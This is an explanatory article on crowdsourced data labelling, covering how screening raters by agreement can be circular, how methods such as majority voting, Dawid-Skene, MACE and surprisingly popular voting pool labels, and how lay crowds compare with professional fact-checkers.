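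Among raters above 99%, those with more experience did better on this task. On a simpler one, judging how positive or negative a text was, the least and most experienced raters both did better than those in between. Self-selection may explain some of the benefit of experience, since experienced raters may have been better at recognising work that didn't suit them. On the first task, 216 people completed the work and 657 opened it but returned it. Returns were more common in the groups that performed best.

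### Why is screening by agreement circular?

Keeping only the raters who agree with one another raises alpha whether or not it makes the labels more accurate. A requester with no gold items may screen raters this way, but the resulting high agreement is not by itself evidence of quality.

*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a particularly strict version of this method. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk raters looked at tweets with a photograph and a city tag, and judged whether the author would stay in that city for less than a day, up to 30 days, or longer. The researchers collected five labels per tweet. In each batch, a statistical model estimated every rater's competence by comparing their labels with everyone else's. The researchers then deleted all the labels of the lowest-scoring rater, recalculated alpha, and repeated these steps until alpha reached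 0.6.

The final alpha averaged 0.68. It could not have been below 0.6, because the researchers would have kept deleting labels until it reached that level. After this and other checks for careless work, an average of 2.5 labels per tweet remained.

Whether accuracy improves depends on why the deleted raters stood out. Many were probably clicking at random, but in the earlier example of 100 headlines, the first rater deleted would be the only one who noticed insinuation.

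Yu and colleagues' data show that a high alpha doesn't guarantee correct labels. They also had six AI models label the tweets, dropped two for agreeing too little with the others, and combined the answers of the remaining four. The human and AI labels matched on only 36% of tweets, while about 46% would match by chance with the same overall mix of answers. At least one of the two labels must therefore have been wrong for nearly two-thirds of the tweets.

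One of the most common causes was misreading the question. When someone tweeted about buying supplies at a local church, the human label was "less than a day", which is a sensible estimate for the church visit, but the question was about time in the city, where the person probably lived. If several raters make this mistake, it becomes part of the group offset, and removing the raters who disagree with them makes the offset worse. Yu and colleagues dealt with such cases by working out why the human and AI labels differed, then rejecting the wrong label or discarding the tweet.

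Zhang and colleagues' data show that a requester can reach almost any level of agreement by deleting enough people. They applied the same kind of competence score to their 276 unselected raters:

| Minimum competence score | Raters kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Batches still covered, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.08 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 0.38 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 0.47 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 7.6% | 0.75 | 18 |

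The strictest cut-off produced more agreement than the $514 search, but it left 12 of the 30 batches with no labels. For raters selected this way, the correlation with expert scores was 0.10, with a confidence interval almost as wide as before.

If each rater labels only a few items, filtering can select raters who agree even when their labels are random. Suppose 20 people label the same five comments by tossing a coin. They form 190 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 32 chance of giving identical answers to all five, so about six pairs will agree perfectly on average.

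Avoiding this circularity requires comparing at least some labels with an outside standard. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had raters on Prolific compare pairs of written answers to search queries. They weighted the votes by competence scores, but this would not help if most raters were failing at the task in the same way, so they also had experts judge a sample of the pairs. They found no sign of such a failure.

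### Removing dissenters along with spammers

Screening by agreement does further damage if the requester wants to know how opinions vary. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods for finding spammers from the labels alone. They needed datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers from several kinds of evidence, and found only two. One contained ratings of harmful language by 123 raters, 19 of whom were spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 people on Mechanical Turk, including 40 spammers.

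Removing the lowest-scoring raters separates spammers from genuine raters more accurately than removing nobody only if more than half of those removed are spammers. In the survey, none of the methods met this condition at any cut-off. With the harmful-language ratings, two of the three did, and they worked best when they removed 2–4% of raters. Once the methods removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters.

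These methods work well against people who answer at random, but real spammers rarely did. Most had label patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If that answer is also the most common one, an agreement filter may keep the spammer and remove a careful rater with an unusual opinion. Two datasets are limited evidence for a general rule, and the original researchers may have misidentified some of the spammers, but the results are a good reason to remove raters sparingly.

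Some screens don't compare a rater's answers with other people's. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of personal judgements about the beauty of images, removed 16 of its 145 raters. Its checks looked for people who rated the same image very differently the second time, or who gave nearly everything the same score. It also deleted individual responses that came too quickly. A rater with strange but consistent taste would pass. However, the first two checks flagged people whose consistency or variation in scores was far from the average, so they would catch fewer careless people in a group where carelessness was common.

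Time spent on a task is a weak screen on its own. When Zhang and colleagues filtered their unselected raters, keeping only those who had taken long enough to read the text and had finished at least three batches, alpha hardly changed. Yelp found that some people accepted tasks hours before submitting them, so the recorded times were a poor measure of how long they had worked.

In *Distributional Ground Truth* (Bakaev, Heil and Gaedke, 2020), 298 Mechanical Turk raters marked buttons, images and other elements on screenshots of university websites. The researchers compared how often each rater used each label with how often trusted students had used it on different screenshots. This comparison predicted the quality of a rater's work better than time did. It would be less useful when raters are looking for toxic comments, because someone who marked a random 5% of comments as toxic could have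 the right mix of labels and still miss nearly every toxic comment.

### Who pays for the screening?

Screening also takes up rejected applicants' time. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for a test that took about half an hour, so the 174 people who failed spent roughly 87 hours on it at about $2 an hour. Some requesters pay nothing to people who fail.

Experience requirements burden raters in a less visible way. Requesters commonly asked for 5,000 approved tasks, and raters on online forums reported taking a median of 2.25 months to reach that number. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* puts this at almost 200 hours, assuming a 20-hour week. Most of that work was poorly paid, because many of the better-paying requesters accepted only raters who already had the experience. The paper's experiments suggest that requesters could have halved the requirement to 2,500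 tasks without much loss of quality.

A fairer method is to offer almost anyone a short paid task and invite those who do well to the main job. The requester then pays for the screening and judges people on relevant work instead of their history. But on subjective tasks this can still produce a biased sample, because the people who do well may be the ones who share the requester's opinions.

Requesters can also turn fewer people away by paying in proportion to quality, as Ipeirotis proposes. Weaker raters would stay on at a lower rate, based on how many raters of their quality would be needed to meet the requester's standard.

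## How much does pooling several raters help, and what can it not fix?

Keeping weaker raters on at lower pay makes sense only if enough of them together can match a better rater. That depends on the items, because a group is more accurate than its members on items that each rater is more likely than not to get right, but less accurate on items that each is more likely to get wrong.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

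Suppose three raters label a comment independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 78%. For any odd number of raters *k*, each with a probability *p* of being right, the formula is

**P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j above k/2**

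where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* raters are right.

The last column of the table is for a mixed job, in which a quarter of the items are hard. Each hard item has 40% of raters getting it right and each easier item has 80%, so the average rater is again right 70% of the time.

| Raters per item | Item that 70% get right | Item that 40% get right | Mixed job |
|---|---|---|---|
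| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 79% |

On the mixed job, accuracy peaks at 80% with about eleven raters, then falls towards 75% as more are added. Untrained groups in the civility simulation similarly got worse beyond five raters. A requester who knows only that raters average 70% accuracy might expect 25 of them to reach 98% together, when they would actually reach 79%.

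### Averaging scores

The group offset limits what averaging can do for scores on a scale, and the correlation between raters' errors shows how tight the limit is. If one rater's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two raters have correlation *r*, the error in the mean of *k* raters has variance

**σ²r + σ²(1 − r) / k**

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. If a single rater is typically off by 2 points and *r* is 0.25, four raters reduce the typical error to 1.3 points and sixteen reduce it to 1.1, but no number of raters can bring it below 1. If the raters' errors were independent, sixteen raters would reduce it to 0.5.

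According to *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), the best judge to add to a group is the one who differs most from the others, and the ideal group has negatively correlated errors. A mediocre rater who errs in the opposite direction from the group can therefore improve the pooled answer more than a good rater who makes the same mistakes as the group.

Requesters can rarely observe errors directly, but they can observe how far raters' scores agree. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from the theory of mental tests, uses this to predict the reliability of an average:

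**R = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)**

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between two individual raters' scores across items, and *R* is the expected correlation between the average of *k* raters and the average of *k* others from the same population. If *r*₁ is 0.3, the reliability *R* is 0.68 with five raters and 0.81 with ten, and reaching 0.9 takes 21.

Like a high alpha, high reliability can hide a shared error. Suppose 20% of the variation in a rater's scores across headlines comes from real differences in how misleading they are, 10% from a group offset that varies from headline to headline, and 70% from noise. Any two raters share the first two parts, so their scores have a correlation of 0.3. If the offset is unrelated to the truth, averaging has these effects:

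| Raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.82 |

Going from 10 raters to 100 makes the scores look almost perfectly reliable but brings them only slightly closer to the truth.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A plain vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information if some raters are much better than others. Snow and colleagues used items with known answers to set each rater's weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already shown how to estimate raters' error rates without known answers. They were working on medical records, where nobody could check a patient's "true" response.

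Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer when the true label is toxic, and how often when it is not. Estimating the matrices requires the true labels, and estimating the true labels requires the matrices, so the method alternates between the two:

1. Start with the majority label for each item.
2. Treat those labels as true, and work out each rater's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
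3. Use these figures to recalculate how likely each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle. A comment that is 60% likely to be toxic now counts as 0.6 of a toxic comment.

In this invented example, three raters label ten comments:

| Comments | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| 4 to 6 | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
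| 7 to 9 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 10 | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

If the majority labels are correct, six comments are toxic and four are not. Ana labelled all six toxic comments "toxic", along with one of the other four. Ben and Cal each labelled only three of the six "toxic", and none of the other four.

Step 3 multiplies how common each label is by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if that label is correct. For comment 10, this comes to 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 if the comment is toxic, and 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.10 if it is not. The comment is therefore 60% likely to be toxic, as Ana answered, even though Ben and Cal both answered "not toxic", because they each miss half of the toxic comments and their answers are weak evidence.

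The next two rounds raise the probability to 83% and 93%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. That is far too confident for ten comments, since Ana may have been oversensitive about the last one. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) reports that weighted majority voting, another pooling method, also gives miscalibrated confidence scores, and that temperature scaling, a common correction, does not fix them.

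Confusion matrices work well against people who always give the same answer. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) looked at players of Phrase Detectives, an online game in which people label whether a phrase refers to something new or something already mentioned. One self-confessed spammer answered "new" at least 92% of the time whatever the true label was. Such a player can be right quite often, because most phrases introduce something new. But because the player is about equally likely to answer "new" under every true label, that answer has almost no effect in step 3.

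The model can't detect an error that most raters share. In the earlier example of 100 headlines, three raters missed all 18 insinuating headlines and a fourth caught them. Dawid-Skene would start from the majority labels and estimate that the fourth rater wrongly calls 23% of fair headlines misleading. It would then give her answers less weight on the 18 headlines that only she labelled correctly. Gold items that include insinuation could prevent this, because fixing their true labels in the model would expose the other three raters' errors.

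### Modelling carelessness and difficulty

A confusion matrix for four possible labels has 12 numbers to estimate for each rater, which is a lot when a rater has labelled only 20 items. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model with four per rater. In MACE, each rater has a probability of trying on each item. A rater who tries always gives the true label, and one who doesn't picks from a personal set of favourite answers regardless of the item.

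MACE's assumption that a rater who makes an effort will give the right answer is false for hard tasks, as Hovy and colleagues acknowledge, but the method still works well for finding careless raters. On three of Snow and colleagues' tasks, its estimates of trustworthiness correlated with raters' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's average agreement with others. MACE should work less well when spammers label much like everyone else, as most did in Fleisig and colleagues' data.

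Other models allow for some items being harder than others. The simplest comes from test theory, and Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, write it as

**P(correct) = σ(θ − β)**

where *θ* is the rater's ability, *β* is the item's difficulty and *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A rater with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of being right about an item of difficulty 0, and a 40% chance at difficulty 1.4.

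An older model, GLAD, instead multiplies the rater's ability by the item's easiness. On the hardest possible yes-or-no item, a competent rater does no better than chance, so GLAD cannot represent an item like the tap-water headline, which may lead most competent raters to the same wrong answer. The test-theory model can represent such items, but without an answer key it still has to identify them from the votes. Wullschleger and colleagues tried such models on six datasets and found them more stable than most of the alternatives but not always the best.

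### Do these models beat a plain vote?

Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2021), in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, present a free software library that includes all these methods except the test-theory models. They report its accuracy on four real datasets:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 89.7% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
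| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 93.2% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 53.6% | 61.5% | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| How adult is a website's content? | 76.3% | 74.8% | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Dawid-Skene was the best of the four on the first three tasks and the worst on the last. Its gain on product listings is larger than it looks, because nearly nine in ten pairs were different products, so always answering "different" would have done almost as well as the majority vote.

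The models help most when raters vary a lot in quality. In Paun and colleagues' comparison, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 88% to 94% on Phrase Detectives, where a few good players had supplied most of the labels and many weaker players had supplied the rest. On Snow and colleagues' sentence-inference task, the better models reached 92–93%, against 90% for a plain vote. The models brought no real gain on event order or word senses, because the plain vote was already 94% and 99% accurate. A model that allowed for difficult items but treated all raters alike did no better than plain voting on sentence inference.

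According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), Dawid-Skene does better when spammers outnumber good raters, because it can pick out the good ones. The paper also describes how it can do worse when there are two kinds of item and some raters are expert in only one, because it gives those raters the most weight on both. For example, people who know the slang of one online community might get too much weight on comments from another.

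Better pooling can also slightly improve an AI model trained on the labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated raters and three, five or seven votes per product. One type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher when trained on Dawid-Skene labels than on majority labels, while a simpler type gained less than one point.

Dawid-Skene seems a reasonable default when each rater has labelled many items and the raters vary in quality. A plain vote is safer when many raters have each labelled only a few items. If the two methods disagree on many items, it is worth having an expert check some of those items.

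### Surprisingly popular answers

All these models assume that the majority is usually right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can pick a minority answer. As with the Bayesian Truth Serum, raters also predict how others will answer, and the rule chooses the answer that is more common than they predicted.

They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is the state's best-known city, so most people said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, gives the figures for this question and for a similar one that the majority got right:

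| Statement | Answered yes | Predicted to answer yes | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania | 67% | 77% | No (correct) |
| Columbia is the capital of South Carolina | 64% | 59% | Yes (correct) |

People who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania expected nearly everyone to agree, and people who knew it wasn't expected most others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predicted a larger share of "yes" answers than there actually was. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because the two groups were about equally confident.

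Prelec and colleagues explain the logic by supposing that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these two figures but not which case they are in, so their predictions of the share saying yes fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share will be 60%, which is below the average prediction. More people than predicted will then have said no, so the method selects "no".

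Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions given to Mechanical Turk raters. Most predictions on those questions were close to an even split, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

On the questions about artwork prices, voting made a shared bias worse. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this same knowledge once for each of them. The new rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

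The first obstacle to using the rule in a labelling job is the number of raters it needs. If 33% of people would correctly answer "no" about Philadelphia, and the average prediction is 23%, a group of five needs at least two "no" votes for the rule to work. That happens 53% of the time, whereas a majority of five would be right only 20% of the time, but reaching 88% takes about 25 raters.

The rule also needs a minority that is well informed. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried it on forecasts, where nobody knows the answer yet:

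| Who predicted what | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Students, American football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students who did well on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Mechanical Turk raters, US elections | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Raters who did well on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball fans, basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences amount to a few games or elections each, so they are weak evidence that the rule helps experts and no evidence that it helps anyone else. Among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule did worse than a plain vote.

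The rule might work on the tap-water headline if the raters who notice the insinuation realise that most people won't. But a false belief can also be more popular than raters expect. If 30% of raters believe a false story and everyone expected 20%, the rule will label the story true.

### Text spans, boxes and rankings

On some tasks, majority voting can fail because raters' answers overlap without matching exactly. Suppose three raters highlight the toxic part of "Typical. Your lot always need everything explained twice." The first highlights everything after "Typical", the second the whole comment, and the third only "Your lot". No two answers are the same, so there is no majority, even though the first two differ by only one word.

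Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation Tasks*, build on earlier work by Braylan and Lease that replaces exact matches with distances. One possible distance between two highlights is the share of all the words either rater marked that only one of them marked:

| | First | Second | Third | Average distance from the others |
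|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Second | 0.13 | – | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.75 | – | 0.73 |

The simplest rule for pooling answers is to select the one closest to the others. Over many items, the distances between answers also show which raters' answers are usually far from everyone else's, so a model can give those raters less weight.

The method needs a different distance for each type of task, but researchers often have one already. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out that any score for comparing an answer with a gold answer can be inverted and used as a distance. For rankings, the distance could be the number of pairs of items that two raters put in opposite orders. Braylan and colleagues found that their general method was competitive with methods designed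 for a single task, and sometimes better.

A requester can also merge answers instead of selecting one. In this example, keeping every word that at least two raters highlighted gives the first rater's answer again, but merging can produce a better answer than any individual's. In Ustalov and colleagues' tests on speech transcripts, a method that lines up the transcripts and votes on each word had an error rate of 13.4% on one set of recordings, compared with 15.7% for methods that weight raters by reliability. Merging is riskier for translations, because parts of two good sentences may not fit together.

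Hosseini, Shah and colleagues extended the surprisingly popular rule to rankings (*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, 2021). Asking people to predict how often others would give every possible ranking would be impractical, since even five items can be ordered in 120 ways. The researchers found that a little information about people's predictions was enough to beat the usual ways of combining rankings.

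Measuring the distances between raters' answers does not correct errors that the raters share. Braylan and colleagues advise against pooling when raters share a systematic bias, when the instructions are ambiguous, or when many different answers are equally valid.

### Should raters discuss their answers?

Discussion can correct a shared error without an answer key because, unlike voting, it lets raters give their reasons. If one rater notices that the tap-water headline insinuates something the article contradicts, she can point it out and the others can check the article.

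If 40% of people get an item right, five independent raters have a 92% chance of including at least one who is right, but only a 32% chance of a correct majority. Discussion would therefore raise accuracy from 32% to 92% if whoever is right always persuaded the others. Real groups will fall short, because the person who is right may be shy or unable to prove it.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that pooling the answers small groups agreed on after face-to-face discussion was more accurate than pooling a large crowd's individual answers. The questions were about general knowledge, where a good argument is fairly easy to recognise. Discussion may help less with the "your lot" comment, because raters can't recover the missing context by talking.

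*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, cites work by Lorenz and colleagues showing that social influence can make raters' errors more alike. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time if they answer independently, but only 70% if they all copy whoever answers first, even though the group then looks unanimous.

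Splitting people into separate groups limits the damage. Fifteen independent raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 95% of the time. If they form three groups of five, and each group casts one vote, each group needs to be right about 87% of the time to match that. Each group would be right 84% of the time by voting without discussion, so discussion would only need to improve accuracy slightly. Discussion costs more than individual voting, so it makes sense to reserve it for disputed items.

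Raters should record their own labels before they discuss an item. The requester can then calculate alpha from those labels, since agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence that the codebook is clear. Comparing labels from before and after discussion on gold items also shows whether raters tended to move towards the right answer or just towards the most confident person in the group.

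### How many raters, and for which items?

Collecting the same number of labels for every item wastes money. If raters are right 70% of the time and both labels are equally common, a unanimous vote of three is right 93% of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right only 70% of the time. Two more raters may well change the two-to-one result, but they can't change the unanimous one.

A requester can instead keep adding raters until one label is ahead by a set number of votes. With the same 70% raters, the rules compare as follows:

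| Rule | Average labels per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 78% |
| Always 5 | 5 | 84% |
| Stop when one label leads by 2 | 3.4 | 84% |
| Always 11 | 11 | 92% |
| Stop when one label leads by 3 | 6.4 | 93% |

These figures assume that all items are equally hard, but Hovy and colleagues found evidence that errors cluster where votes are split. When they dropped the 10% of items whose MACE labels were least certain, accuracy on the rest rose from 93% to 95% for sentence inference and from 94% to 97% for event order. This implies that only around 70% of the dropped labels were correct.

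The rule needs a limit on the number of labels per item. On an item that 40% of raters get right, waiting for a lead of three takes about eight labels on average and gives the right answer only 23% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. If votes are still close after seven or nine raters, the requester would do better to send the item to an expert or check whether the codebook covers it. Early agreement can also be wrong, since raters who all miss an insinuation will reach a lead of three after only three labels.

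For scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of raters needed for a given reliability, but a small pilot is more informative. The requester could have 20 raters label 100 items that experts have also labelled, then draw random groups of different sizes, such as three, five and nine, to see how accuracy changes. If accuracy is still rising at nine raters, more are worth considering. If it levels off at 80% and the job needs 90%, the money should go towards a better codebook, practice or different raters.

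## Can a pool of lay raters judge truthfulness as well as professionals?

A pool of raters can match a professional even if its accuracy levels off well below 100%, because professionals also disagree with each other. Three fact-checkers researched the same 207 articles and could rate each one true, misleading or false, or say they couldn't tell. All three gave the same answer for only 49% of the articles. A crowd is therefore as good as a fact-checker if it agrees with fact-checkers as much as they agree with each other. Two research teams made this comparison in 2021 and came to opposite conclusions.

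### Two experiments that seem to conflict

The 207 articles come from an experiment by Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook supplied the articles, most of which its systems had picked out as possibly false or widely shared. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans each judged 20 of them from the headline and opening lines, and half of the raters also saw the publisher's name. All raters answered seven questions related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

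The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The mean score of eight politically balanced raters who saw the publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' mean at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. When most of the fact-checkers rated one article true but not another, a crowd of 26 gave the true one a higher score 86% of the time. Ten raters cost about 90 cents per article.

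In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel, Sanderson and colleagues tested crowds on newly published news. Each day they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and neither. Fact-checkers from major news outlets and about 90 American adults judged each full article within 72 hours of publication. The lay raters made 12,883 judgements of 135 articles.

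The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct. Crowds chosen at random or balanced by politics matched that answer less than 63% of the time, whereas a single fact-checker agreed with the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

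In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), two members of the team, suggest three reasons why their results were worse than Allen and colleagues'. All their articles came from low-quality sites, their raters read whole articles instead of headlines, and they collected judgements before other outlets had much time to check the stories, whereas many of the articles from Facebook were months or years old.

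### Was the scoring fair?

Part of the conflict comes from how the two teams scored the professionals. Resnick and colleagues point out that Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average contains less noise, so it is easier to predict. If fact-checkers' scores correlate at 0.62 with one another, anyone's scores will correlate about 16% more strongly with the average of three than with a single fact-checker. The crowd's 0.66 would then fall to about 0.57, below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues' own supplementary data also show the crowd slightly behind a single fact-checker when both are compared with the same target.

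Godel and colleagues' comparison was also uneven, because they scored each fact-checker against a smaller panel than they used to score the crowd. Resnick and colleagues think this could have favoured either side, depending on how ties were resolved. They also calculate that an accuracy of around 65% on 135 articles has a margin of error of eight percentage points. A gap of about ten points is suggestive, but the real difference could be much smaller.

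### Comparing every panel with the same journalist

Resnick and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. They used 368 articles drawn from both of the other studies, and had Mechanical Turk raters in the United States score how misleading each one was, from 1 to 7. They assigned raters at random to one of three conditions:

- **No research:** raters skimmed the article for about a minute and then scored it.
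- **Own search:** raters also spent up to five minutes searching for evidence for and against the article, and pasted in the best link they found.
- **Links found by others:** raters reviewed up to four links that people in the own-search condition had submitted. These were the most popular link overall and the most popular among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article, for a total of 54 ratings per article. Four experienced journalists also rated the articles, doing their own searches.

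To score a panel of lay raters or journalists, the researchers set one journalist aside and correlated the panel's average ratings with that journalist's. They repeated this for each of the four journalists and averaged the results. One journalist scored 0.65, two scored 0.70 and three scored 0.73. The researchers then drew random lay panels of every size up to 54 to find how many lay raters it took to reach each of these scores.

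| | No research | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one lay rater with a journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Lay raters needed to equal one journalist | 7.69 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Lay raters needed to equal two | More than 54 | 7.08 | 13.55 |
| Lay raters needed to equal three | More than 54 | 15.22 | More than 54 |

A figure of 7.69 means using eight raters for 69% of the articles and seven for the rest.

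The job paid $1 per article if raters did their own searches and 50 cents if they didn't. Matching one journalist cost about $4 per article either way. Matching two cost about $8 with searches, but without them even 54 raters, at $27, were not enough.

The figure of 15.22 is imprecise. When the researchers recalculated it on 500 random resamples of the articles, 95% of the results fell between 8 and 53. The resampling also doesn't account for the choice of journalists, and one unusual journalist among the four could have lowered the standard that the crowd had to meet. As a check, the researchers used Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers as the standard for the articles that both studies had rated. It took 3.55 own-search raters to equal one fact-checker and 16.22 to equal two, so the claim that a crowd can match one professional is much safer than the claim that it can match three.

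### Why did shared links help large panels less?

Two lay raters who did their own searches had a correlation of 0.47. The Spearman-Brown formula from the previous section then predicts the correlation between the averages of two groups of eighteen:

**R = 18 × 0.47 / (1 + 17 × 0.47) = 0.94**

Resnick and colleagues observed exactly this figure. Lay raters were much noisier than journalists, but the noise averaged out as the formula predicts.

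The same reasoning predicts how well a panel will match a journalist. If one lay rater has a correlation of *c* with a journalist, and two lay raters have a correlation of *r*₁ with each other, the average of *k* raters should have a correlation with the journalist of

**c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁))**

For 18 own-search raters this gives 0.74, which again matches the observed value. As *k* grows, the result approaches *c*/√*r*₁, which is the most that any number of raters could achieve. The calculation below uses the researchers' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between individual raters, for *r*₁:

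| Condition | One rater with a journalist | Agreement between raters | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0.463 | 0.422 | 0.71 |
| Own search | 0.521 | 0.458 | 0.77 |
| Links found by others | 0.524 | 0.510 | 0.73 |

Individual raters who saw shared links agreed with one another more than those who did their own searches, but they agreed no more with the journalists. The extra agreement must therefore have been largely shared error, which averaging can't remove. Resnick and colleagues also conclude that people who look at the same few links may be misled in the same way. A requester who looked only at agreement between raters would have chosen the wrong condition for a large panel.

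Whether raters use shared links or do their own search hardly matters for a very small panel. With one rater per article, shared links did slightly better in 71% of the resamples, but with five raters, individual searching did better in 98%. Resnick and colleagues suspect the best method would combine the two. For example, raters could search for themselves and then look at what people with different politics had found.

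A crowd that matches three journalists may still do worse than a larger panel of them. If two journalists' ratings have a correlation of 0.65, the formula gives a limit of 0.81 for a very large panel of journalists, compared with 0.77 for lay raters.

### Did searching help, or did it select better raters?

Before rating any articles, people had to label a sample item, pass a quiz on the instructions and answer at least two of four political knowledge questions. The own-search version was harder, and more people gave up or failed:

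| | No research | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the condition | 1,530 | 2,185 | 1,583 |
| Qualified | 623 (41%) | 622 (28%) | 622 (39%) |
| Rated at least one article | 404 | 500 | 397 |

The own-search raters may therefore have already been more diligent or skilled, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge. This can't explain the benefit of shared links, because about as many people qualified in that condition as in the one without research, so looking at outside evidence does seem to help.

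It is less certain that raters do better when they search for evidence themselves than when they are given shared links. Those who did their own searches were no better individually, and their advantage appeared only after their ratings were averaged. This fits independent errors better than the explanation that the own-search group was mainly selected for diligence. Researchers could settle the question by giving all raters the same qualification test before assigning them to conditions.

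### Why were liberals closer to the journalists?

When raters did their own searches, it took 2.13 liberals to equal one journalist and 6.82 to equal three. It took 5.48 conservatives to equal one journalist, and even 18 were not enough to equal two journalists. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, Democrats' ratings were also closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' ratings were.

The experiment measures agreement with journalists, who have a group offset of their own. Liberals may be closer to them because of shared politics rather than because they are better at recognising misleading articles, so this result alone doesn't justify hiring only liberals.

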